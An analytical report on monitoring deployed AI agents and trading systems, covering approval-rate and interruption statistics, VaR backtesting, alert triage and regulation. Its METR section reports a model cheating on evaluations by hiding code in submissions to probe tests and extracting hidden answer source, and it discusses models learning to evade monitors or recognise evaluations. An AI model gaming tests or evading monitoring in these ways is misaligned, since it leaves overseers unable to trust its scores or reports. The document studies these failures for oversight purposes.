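In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the discussions with a review of 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards, and one said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

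Developers also often lack a record of the right answers. Once a system is in use, evidence that its output was correct may arrive late, be too expensive to collect or never exist, so nobody can check the indicator against the outcome. Participants named Goodhart's law as a major challenge, along with the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. It can lead people to choose poor measures, and may explain why dashboards show approvals and action counts, which the software already logs. The NIST report collects expert opinion from the spring of 2025, so it is better evidence of what practitioners found difficult than of how often their indicators fail.

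### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate may be high because nearly all the commands are safe or because users hardly read the prompts.

The approval rate can't separate these explanations. Let d be the share of commands that are dangerous and c the share of dangerous commands that the user catches. Let f be the share of safe commands that the user rejects anyway, for instance after a change of mind. The approval rate is then:

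(1 − d)(1 − f) + d(1 − c)

The table sets f at 3% and varies the other two. The shares of dangerous commands are invented.

| Dangerous commands | Share the user catches | Approval rate | Dangerous commands approved per 10,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 100% | 96.9% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 13.6% | 97.0% | 9 |
| 2% | 100% | 95.1% | 0 |
| 2% | 13.6% | 96.8% | 173 |

A careful user with a fairly safe agent approves 96.9% of prompts, while a careless user whose agent is twenty times as dangerous approves 96.8%. The two rates are nearly the same because ordinary rejections are much more common than dangerous commands.

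In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval clicks were therefore a poor measure of attention from the start, and they became a worse one as the session went on. This isn't Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because nobody was trying to raise the approval rate.

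Testers may care less about a practice project than developers care about their own code, so real users could well do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts commands into safe and risky) replaces most permission prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. All of those commands were dangerous, so the comparison doesn't show how often the classifier would block safe ones.

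Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, which indicates how much a human check would add. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16. Both presumably miss some of the same harmless-looking commands, so the two checks are not fully independent, much like Citigroup's value field and soft limit.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI can create false confidence because the two may share blind spots. They also expect human checking to become the main limit on useful work by agents. Their paper is economic theory and doesn't measure either effect, but the concern about shared blind spots is reasonable when one company builds both the agent and the classifier that checks it.

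Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap suggests that they read plans more closely. It doesn't prove that they should reject more individual requests, because a plan gives people more to disagree with.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have turned off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for some shell commands. An overseer who saw only the approval rate wouldn't know how many commands had run without a prompt.

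### Interruptions and human involvement

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had used it about 750 times. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but they may also set harder tasks, on which more goes wrong.

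Users often interrupt an agent for reasons that have little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had already received enough help. A count of interruptions therefore includes many routine events, like California's disengagement figures, and it omits any dangerous moment that nobody noticed.

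A fall in interventions is also hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Success on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so a better agent is the more likely explanation.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so supervision was weaker than the average suggests on the work that is hardest to check. Claude made these classifications too, and it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none,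 so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower.

### Training, selection and guessing the measure

Training can create target pressure, for example if a developer rewards an agent for having fewer flagged steps. In the reward-model experiments mentioned earlier, optimizing too hard against a learned score made the true results worse. Similarly, training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can make that monitor less informative. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, welcomed OpenAI's choice not to train GPT-5.6 Sol this way, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions.

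Developers can also create pressure on a score without training on it, by keeping whichever version of a model scores best. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much luck such a choice can involve. Wang ran trading agents based on six models through past periods in the US stock market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

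If returns follow a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If a developer then tests six equally good models once each and picks the one with the highest return, that return will be about 5.8 points above the model's true average, purely through luck. This is regressional Goodhart, and more runs of each model would reduce it.

Choosing models by their safety record could have the worse effect of favoring models that hide misbehavior. METR writes that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they may have learned to evade detection as developers kept training and revising them. This is a warning about a possibility, so the evidence that selection weakens safety indicators is still mostly indirect.

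An agent can also work out during a task what the overseer measures, even if nobody trained it on that indicator, although earlier training may have taught it to look for such shortcuts. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

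### One model, three time horizons

These exploits made METR's main measurement almost useless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task prohibited as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

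The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's estimated horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 15 hours. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, which is the standard rule, 57% if the tester discards the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its estimated horizon would probably be below 15 hours under the standard rule and above 15 hours under the other two. When METR discarded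 cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

Each of these rules can bias the estimate of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the attempts with cheating is fair only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks make it look too capable.

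METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

A dashboard that displayed only 11.3 hours would make the model look ordinary. Transformer notes that this is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. An honest model that failed the same tasks would get the same score, so the display would hide the cheating. If the dashboard displayed only 270 hours, an overseer might think the model could reliably do nearly seven weeks of human work. The range for the 71-hour figure extends to more than five years of full-time work, so that figure is a less reasonable compromise than it looks.

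This is a fairly clear case of Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because the model raised its score without doing the work that the score should represent. Any cheating that METR missed would count as success under all three rules. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Compliant wording and empty deferrals

Overseers can also read an agent's written explanations, but careful wording doesn't guarantee a careful decision. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), of the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, tested this in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* with 300 invented banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. For each case, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, could approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline.

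A useful deferral specifies what information is missing, why it matters and what would settle the case. An empty deferral only sounds responsible, like one in the study that began, "The case requires further review due to the complexity of the situation."

In one version of the experiment, the model received a written policy and interpreted it by itself. In the other, software outside the model also enforced rules, such as deferring any case with a completeness score below 0.15 before the model saw it. The experiment tested both versions under normal conditions and three kinds of stress, for a total of 2,400 decisions.

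Under normal conditions, 27% of deferrals were empty with the written policy alone and 7% with the outside rules. Accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. But the model didn't write better deferrals. With the outside rules, about 41% of the deferrals it wrote were empty, and the overall rate fell because every deferral made by a rule automatically got full marks. The test's correct answers came from fixed rules about risk scores, warning flags and completeness. The outside rules used the same information, so part of the accuracy gain may come from the test's design.

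The drop from 27% to 7% could also be due to chance. Its adjusted p-value was 0.16, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, because the model seldom deferred with the written policy alone. The reported uncertainty is consistent with just three empty deferrals out of 11. The evidence is stronger for cases where the researchers had removed information. In those cases, 45% of deferrals were empty with the written policy and 9% with the rules (adjusted p = 0.004).

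In those incomplete cases, accuracy with the outside rules fell to 39%, although the deferrals remained informative. An overseer who watched only deferral quality would have missed the drop. The researchers reasonably conclude that accuracy and explanation quality need separate measures.

The measure of empty wording is itself a proxy. A deferral earns points on a checklist for features such as a number, the word "specifically" or a length of more than 30 words. The empty example scored 0.45 out of 1 for explanation, partly because it contained the words "due to". A model trained on this score could learn to include phrases that earn points.

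De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González call the pattern they found an example of Goodhart's law. But they didn't train or reward the model for compliant wording. A simpler explanation is that the measure was poor, since official-sounding text was probably never good evidence of a sound deferral.

### Trading agents: returns, exposure and drawdown

Language models now also run trading accounts, where the most obvious indicator is the return. The return compares only the starting and final balances, so testers often add the maximum drawdown, the largest percentage fall from an earlier peak. An account that rises from $100,000 to $150,000 and then drops to $110,000 has a return of 10% and a maximum drawdown of about 27%.

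Two live tests report both, along with volatility. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) covers American shares and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran four agents on five models from 1 August to 30 September, with two shares and two cryptocurrencies, and updated a leaderboard daily. But drawdown and volatility show only what exposure led to during the test period, so two calm months can make a heavily exposed account look safe.

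Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on exposure in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their laboratory runs a platform on which users set up agents to trade cryptocurrency futures and similar contracts. Most accounts used pretend money at live prices. The agents made 14,596 trades between June and August 2026. They won 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a group of ordinary traders, and lost money overall.

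Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the market's volatility when the agent opened them. Median leverage was 5 in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest. At that leverage, a price move of about 20% against a position uses up the money behind it. If hourly price changes are independent, a move of that size is about 13 daily standard deviations in the calmest group but only 2.3 in the most volatile. A dashboard that displayed leverage would make the two groups look equally risky.

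An exchange automatically closes a position when losses have used up most of the money behind it, which traders call liquidation. The liquidation rate was 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the wildest. Liquidated positions were only 3.2% of the total but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed price trends and had their trading frequency set to the maximum held about 11% of positions but accounted for about 62% of liquidations. An average across all agents would have hidden how concentrated liquidations were in that group.

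In 45% of the turns in which they opened positions, agents wrote down how far the price could move before liquidation. Positions opened with this statement were the same size as those opened without it, but 5.8% of them ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think agents tend to state the distance when they are about to trade aggressively. An overseer who took the statement as a sign of caution would have been misled, as with the empty deferrals.

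The number of trades is no better as a guide to risk. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays recorded markets, so it isn't a live test, but it reports trading activity, return and drawdown together. These are its results for an agent that used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model:

| Market | Contracts traded | Return | Maximum drawdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin price | 1,318 | −6.5% | 36% |
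| New York temperature | 234 | +0.7% | 3.4% |
| College football | 145 | −3.4% | 3.6% |
| Professional football game | 380 | −1.9% | 3.0% |

The agent lost about twice as much on bitcoin as on college football, but the bitcoin drawdown was ten times as large. It traded more than twice as many contracts on the professional football game as on college football, but its loss and drawdown were both smaller.

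A trading agent's good return may have little to do with its language model. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system with two language-model analysts. Its practice account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, with a maximum drawdown of 26.8%. Over the same period, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%, with a maximum drawdown of 6.3%. The account ran on fixed backup rules the whole time, without the language models. The paper states this clearly, but a dashboard labelled "AI trading agent" could easily have led viewers to credit the models with the gain.

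Even when language models make the trading decisions, returns may mostly reflect the market. In Wang's test on past data, exposure to the market and to common investment styles accounted for a median of 78% of the return. The shares the agents chose did no better than randomly chosen shares from the same sector. An overseer who ranked such agents by return in a rising market would mostly be ranking them by how much market risk they took. In all these trading tests, the main fault is a poor measure, although a firm that picks agents by return would add target pressure.

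### How much can outsiders check?

Much of this evidence comes from artificial tests or from organisations with an interest in the results. Anthropic sells the tool whose classifier it compared with human reviewers. Santander's researchers tested rules they had designed, and Barton's laboratory studied its own platform. Agents and people may behave differently in ordinary work, and companies may be selective about the data they publish.

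This objection matters most for estimates of how often indicators fail. We can't assume that engineers working on their own company's database would catch 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even an artificial test can show that a failure is possible, and METR's three time horizons remain very different regardless of how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave outside a test.

The same user habits can easily support different conclusions, including ones that suit the company publishing the data. In February 2026, Anthropic interpreted the rise in automatic approval, together with more frequent interruptions, as a sign of active monitoring. In August, when it was replacing most permission prompts, it interpreted the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. Both interpretations could be true, since users may watch the work closely while ignoring the prompts.

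Some results are more credible because they go against the interests of the organizations that published or approved them. Barton and colleagues reported that their own platform's agents lost money. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, and the company could have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, and the record rate of detected cheating was unflattering to OpenAI.

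Data from real use would answer part of the objection, but developers hold most of it. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode. Outsiders would need the session records to check this. METR describes a similar limit on its own work, saying that testing before release can't establish whether models have merely become better at evading a developer's monitoring, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

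## How can an overseer detect that an indicator has stopped tracking risk, and what helps?

Unlike most people who oversee AI agents, a trading firm learns at the end of each day how much it made or lost, so it can check its risk figure against the losses that followed. Banks call this backtesting. The regulators who wrote the international rules for backtesting VaR also published the test's error rates, which show how much it can reveal.

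### The Basel test of VaR

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) tells supervisors to count exceptions, days when the loss exceeds the VaR, over the latest 250 trading days. An accurate 99% VaR model averages 2.5 exceptions over that period. The green zone (up to four) normally has no consequences. In the yellow zone (five to nine), the multiplier in the capital rule rises from 3 to between 3.4 and 3.85, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone (ten or more), it rises to 4.

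If every day has the same chance p of an exception, and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is:

C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The sum of the results for k = 0 to 4 is the chance that a model lands in the green zone. In the committee's figures, "coverage" is the share of days on which the loss stays within the VaR.

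| True coverage | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of a green result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still passes about 44% of the time. Allowing only two exceptions would cut that to 12%, but accurate models would then fail 46% of the time. The committee chose three zones because it knew that no single cut-off works well. Yet it also wrote that green results carry "only a small chance of erroneously accepting an inaccurate model". The chance is small for a model with 96% coverage, but not for one with 98%.

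If daily results follow a bell curve, a model with 98% coverage instead of 99% reports a VaR about 12% too low. Begley and colleagues linked a fall in banks' equity to under-reporting of about 20%, which would mean coverage of about 97%. A bank that under-reported by that much would still get a green result about one year in ten.

The penalties don't quite remove the incentive to understate VaR either. Suppose a bank understates its VaR by 12% and the supervisor applies every increase in the multiplier automatically. The bank's probability-weighted average multiplier is 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank. But that multiplier applies to a smaller VaR, so the bank's average capital requirement is still about 4% lower. Supervisors can also investigate a bank or forbid it to use its model, and a bank may fear that more than the multiplier. The current rules, published by the Bank for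 International Settlements (BIS), start from a multiplier of 1.5 but raise it in the same proportions, by 13% at five exceptions and a third at ten.

### Why rare harms are so hard to check

More data would help, but the amount needed grows quickly as the harm gets rarer. Over four years, an accurate model averages 10 exceptions and a model with 98% coverage averages 20. A supervisor who rejected every model with 15 or more exceptions would wrongly reject about 8% of the accurate models and wrongly accept about 10% of the models with 98% coverage.

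To detect a doubling of risk about this reliably, an overseer needs a period in which the normal risk would produce about ten events, however many days that takes. For the trading account that loses more than $100,000 about once every 500 trading days, that means 5,000 trading days, or about 20 years, and the developers would have rewritten the program many times by then.

The overseer could test a more common event instead. A 95% VaR should have 12.5 exceptions a year, so there is more data. But a model that understates risk by 12% would pass about a third of the time, even with a cut-off strict enough to reject about 13% of accurate models. Ordinary losses may also be a poor guide to extreme ones. The account that had sold put options could pass a 95% test every year until a crash.

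The size of each exception is useful extra evidence and is easy to record. It would have distinguished the two invented accounts with the same VaR. The Basle Committee advises supervisors to worry more about losses far above the VaR. It also suggests testing each trading unit separately to locate the source of a problem, but this produces more false alarms. If a bank has 20 units with accurate models and independent results, the chance that at least one leaves the green zone in a given year is about 90%.

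The recorded profit or loss is also an imperfect measure of what the model predicts. Suppose a desk's positions have a daily standard deviation of $10 million, so that the correct VaR is $23.3 million, and the desk also earns $5 million a day in fees. Because the fees offset part of every loss, a VaR of only $18.3 million would have exceptions on exactly 1% of days and would look accurate in the backtest. The committee therefore urges banks to run a second test on hypothetical results, meaning what the previous evening's positions would have gained or lost if nobody had traded.

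All these probabilities assume that exceptions are independent, but exceptions cluster in crises. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied would have passed easily just before their models failed.

### Audits, bunching and missing results

When losses are too rare to count, an overseer can check a random sample of cases by a slower but better method. Some firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reinvestigated a random sample of closed alerts about possible market abuse. Suppose staff close 10,000 alerts a year and 1% of those closures are mistakes. A random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If each review takes half an hour, the larger sample takes 150 hours.

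The sample has to include cases that looked safe, because checking only cases that looked worrying can't reveal what the indicator misses. But if an overseer audits 25 of the trading account's 250 days at random, there is a 59% chance that the sample includes none of the five stressed days. Auditing all five and a random sample of the rest would be better.

The better method also has to be independent of the first. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) gives the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a main mirror whose shape was wrong by about two microns. NASA's contractor had tested the mirror with badly calibrated instruments, and nobody made an effective independent check. Citigroup's value field and soft limit also lacked this independence.

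Readings that bunch just below a limit can show that people are responding to it. Suppose the account's limit on gross exposure is $5 million. In one year, 20 closing readings fall between $4.9 million and $5 million, but only six fall between $4.8 million and $4.9 million. If the limit had no effect, each of these 26 readings would be about equally likely to fall in either band, and the chance of 20 or more landing in the upper band would be about 0.5%.

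That is good evidence that the limit is affecting the account, but not that anyone is hiding risk. A program that stops buying when it reaches the limit would produce the same pattern, and the limit would be working as intended. To tell the difference, the overseer needs to find out where the rest of the exposure went, for instance by checking readings from other times of day or related accounts.

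An indicator that improves while outcomes don't is another warning. Gasser and colleagues list several signs that an AI test is decaying, including a sudden jump to near the top of the scale, shrinking differences between the best systems, gains that don't appear in real use, and leaks of test material into training data. OpenAI disclosed such leaks for several benchmarks in its technical report on GPT-4. A leak is fairly strong evidence of decay, but the other signs can have innocent causes. Scores also bunch near the top when every system has become good at the task, and activity can grow faster than results because of human bottlenecks, as Demirer and colleagues found for AI-written code.

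A comparison group would help to identify the cause. A firm could attach a bonus to low exposure for a randomly chosen half of its accounts and keep measuring both halves. If exposure falls only in the accounts with the bonus, and their losses don't fall too, the bonus has probably distorted the exposure reading. If the link between exposure and losses weakens in both halves, changed conditions are the more likely cause. Goodhart made a similar comparison between monetary aggregates, but the targeted ones weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. The test needs enough losses to compare, so it works best for a firm with many accounts.

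### Better screens and automatic stops

Showing a reading beside its limit is probably the easiest improvement. If the dashboard shows "$4.6 million of $5 million" instead of just "$4.6 million", the overseer doesn't have to remember the limit. Knight Capital's staff had to remember theirs. But people may start to treat the $5 million as an allowance to use up.

The engineers Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed ecological interface design for complicated systems such as power plants. Its displays show the physical relationships that should hold between readings, so an operator can notice a broken relationship even if nobody anticipated the fault. At Three Mile Island, such a display might have plotted the water's temperature and pressure against its boiling point, which would have made it easier to see that steam was forming while the level gauge rose.

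In experiments with simulated plants, people often diagnosed unfamiliar faults better with such displays. It is less clear how well the approach would work for trading, where no physical law links the readings. A trading screen could still show what the current holdings would lose if every price fell by 10%, which would be more useful than a position count.

A clear display doesn't help an overseer who can't act in time. A hard limit that triggers an automatic stop removes that delay. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had no such stop on the account involved. Citigroup's hard limits blocked more than half of the mistaken basket by value, which is better evidence that such stops work.

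Automatic stops can also create risk. Suppose the trading program buys $1.2 million of one stock and then tries to sell short $1 million of another to offset it. If the stop blocks the second order, net exposure is $1.2 million instead of $200,000. Citigroup's unmatched purchase in 2018 lost money in roughly this way. A stop should therefore normally allow orders that reduce exposure, but the system must then identify those orders reliably.

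### Too many alerts

The FCA found that at some firms a few staff handled a large volume of market abuse alerts, which put them under heavy pressure. The review didn't measure how many real problems they missed. In the experiment with Claude Code, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that repetition can make reviewers miss more.

Ranking alerts by possible loss helps staff catch the largest ones when they can't review every alert. Suppose 200 alerts arrive in a day, ten with possible losses of $1 million each and 190 with possible losses of $10,000 each. If staff have time to review only 40, they will see all ten large ones by ranking the alerts, but only two on average by taking them in order of arrival.

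Ranking alerts could easily fail because it needs a good estimate of the loss. An alert with a missing value should go to the top of the list, because the gap may be part of the problem. The system should group related alerts, since one error can appear as hundreds of moderate orders, as it did at Citigroup. Anyone who knows the ranking rule can hide by keeping each order small, so staff need to check some low-ranked alerts at random.

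Setting alert thresholds carefully can reduce the number of alerts before anyone has to rank them. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, found that some firms' thresholds didn't suit the securities or types of account they were monitoring, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). A single threshold of $25 million might produce constant alerts for the largest companies and none for a small company whose total daily trading is below that amount.

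### Making a number harder to game

The remedies so far deal mostly with poor displays and slow reactions. If people are acting to change the reading, the overseer has to make that harder or less rewarding.

An overseer can use several measures that constrain one another. The developers with the five o'clock bonus lower the closing exposure but increase the day's trading volume and costs, so an overseer who watches all three is more likely to notice. This works best when improving one number dishonestly makes another worse. Two measures that depend on the same data or have the same blind spot add much less.

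Extra indicators also produce extra false alarms. If a dashboard has 20 independent indicators, and each gives a false alarm on 5% of days, there will be at least one false alarm on 64% of days. The overseer could wait for two alarms at once, which would happen by chance on only 26% of days, but would then miss any problem that only one indicator detects.

An overseer can also measure exposure at random times, without warning. If the program keeps its exposure low for only ten minutes of an eight-hour day, a random reading will fall within those ten minutes about 2% of the time. Averaging exposure over the whole period also makes temporary cuts less effective, such as the quarter-end cuts in repo borrowing by banks that reported snapshots.

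A surprise measurement works only if the people or systems under test can't recognise it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Gasser and colleagues warn that AI models can also recognise evaluations and behave differently during them, without a developer telling them to.

A firm can avoid most of the problems of a secret measure by making the measure public and keeping only the timing secret. Developers who know that their bonus depends on exposure at random times can still challenge a wrong reading. If they don't know what the firm measures, they can't point out errors or learn what to improve, and outsiders can't judge whether the measure is fair.

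A third option is to keep diagnosis separate from reward, so that nobody gains by changing the number used to find problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this when people would do useful work without a bonus. Campbell's comparison of Chicago's votes and its census also supports it, though it is only an anecdote. OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against a monitor of its written reasoning is a version of the same idea. The drawback is that the company gives up a direct way to train out the bad behaviour the monitor finds.

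Staff also have to believe in the separation, and some at Amazon did not believe the company's promise about token use. A firm could make such a promise more credible by giving managers only team totals, or by sending individual figures to a separate safety team. But either step would make it harder for a manager to help someone who is struggling.

### Metrics with an expiry date

Gasser and colleagues want AI regulators, auditors and standards bodies to plan for their own measures to fail. They propose three principles:

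- Reflexive oversight means that an institution regularly examines its own measures and categories. If a platform optimizes for engagement, a panel of its engineers, independent researchers and affected users would ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure.
- Metrics pluralism means keeping separate measures of things such as safety, robustness and fairness, because a single combined score can hide a fall in one of them.
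- Learning from decay means investigating why a measure failed before replacing it. Benchmarks would become invalid after a set time unless someone showed that they still worked.

The first principle is useful for a periodic review but too slow for a dashboard. No panel could have stopped Knight's orders, so firms still need fixed limits for decisions that take seconds. A review can also become routine. Knight reviewed its controls, but the SEC found that it mostly listed the existing ones and checked that they worked as intended, giving too little attention to risks such as a malfunction in the order router. Gasser and colleagues suggest using several evaluators with different incentives, which might catch an omission like this but costs more.

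They support the first principle with American rules for AI-enabled medical devices, which call for an advance plan describing how a device will change and how each change will be validated. This precedent is weaker than they suggest, because such a plan covers changes to the device and doesn't necessarily make anyone reconsider the measure used to judge the device.

A regulator with five separate scores must still combine them somehow to decide whether to allow the system. If it doesn't explain how, the developer can emphasize whichever score looks best. Setting a minimum for each measure in advance would be clearer than using an average, because a high accuracy score couldn't then make up for a failure on safety.

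Expiry dates are probably the most useful of the proposals for a trading firm. If the threshold that Citigroup raised during the pandemic had lapsed after six months, somebody would have had to justify keeping it. Letting a threshold like this lapse causes little disruption, because the firm can go back to the old one.

An expiry date is harder to apply to a measure of rare harm. Refinery explosions are too rare for anyone to show within a year that an indicator of them still works, just as 250 days of data are too few to distinguish two VaR models. A strict rule would force overseers to drop good indicators, while a lenient one would let them renew bad ones without real evidence. Overseers could instead require whatever check is possible in the time, such as an audit of whether staff still record small leaks properly.

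Replacing a measure also interrupts the record. California's disengagement reports ended in 2026, so researchers can't use them to tell whether later cars need fewer takeovers. Collecting the old and new measures side by side for a year would take more work, but it would let people estimate how one relates to the other. That estimate may hold only under that year's conditions.

Gasser and colleagues say that all metrics decay "under sufficient optimization pressure". This claim is hard to test, because anyone can say that a metric that hasn't decayed hasn't yet faced enough pressure. Whether or not it is true, a metric that might fail is worth checking regularly, especially if the harm a check could prevent far outweighs the effort of checking.

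### What the rules require of trading firms

In the United States, the main rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It covers brokers and dealers with direct access to a market. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out the requirements:

- The firm must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole.
- It must reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates.
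- Its surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately.
- It must control the financial checks itself, review the whole system at least once a year and have its chief executive certify the controls.

The rule covers many of the faults at Knight Capital, but it was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC found that Knight's controls couldn't enforce a threshold for the whole firm, and that its 2012 certification lacked a statement that the controls complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The trading loss was nearly 40 times as large, so a lack of financial incentive is unlikely to explain the weak controls.

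European Union rules require five kinds of check before an order reaches the market, covering its price, value and volume, the number of messages the firm sends, and how often a strategy can repeat itself without human approval. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published guidance on these checks in February 2026. It followed a review that national regulators carried out after the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains what supervisors expect.

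Several measures address faults like Citigroup's. Firms must have hard limits that traders can't override, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has done a thorough review. Limits must apply to a whole order as well as to the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into. For soft limits, ESMA recommends requiring traders to do something active to dismiss a warning, such as retyping the order details. That would stop a trader from dismissing 711 warnings with one click, although someone who had misunderstood the units field might type 58 million again.

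The guidance also covers gradual change. Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can together amount to a material change. This matters especially for trading systems that use AI, which developers may retrain often. Firms must also test whether their systems can handle twice the volume of the previous six months. If they include their monitoring screens in that test, they may learn in advance whether the figures lag in a busy market, as Knight's did.

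Britain still has its own version of these rules. The FCA's August 2025 review of ten firms that trade with their own money added no new requirements. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, but at some firms compliance staff understood those checks poorly, and in some cases nobody had documented who was responsible for them. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two firms to formally attest that they would make the necessary improvements.

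The FCA based its review largely on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, along with data requests and meetings. This evidence should be enough to find a missing control or an unclear line of responsibility, but it is less likely to reveal that a well-documented limit applies to a number that no longer tracks the firm's risk.
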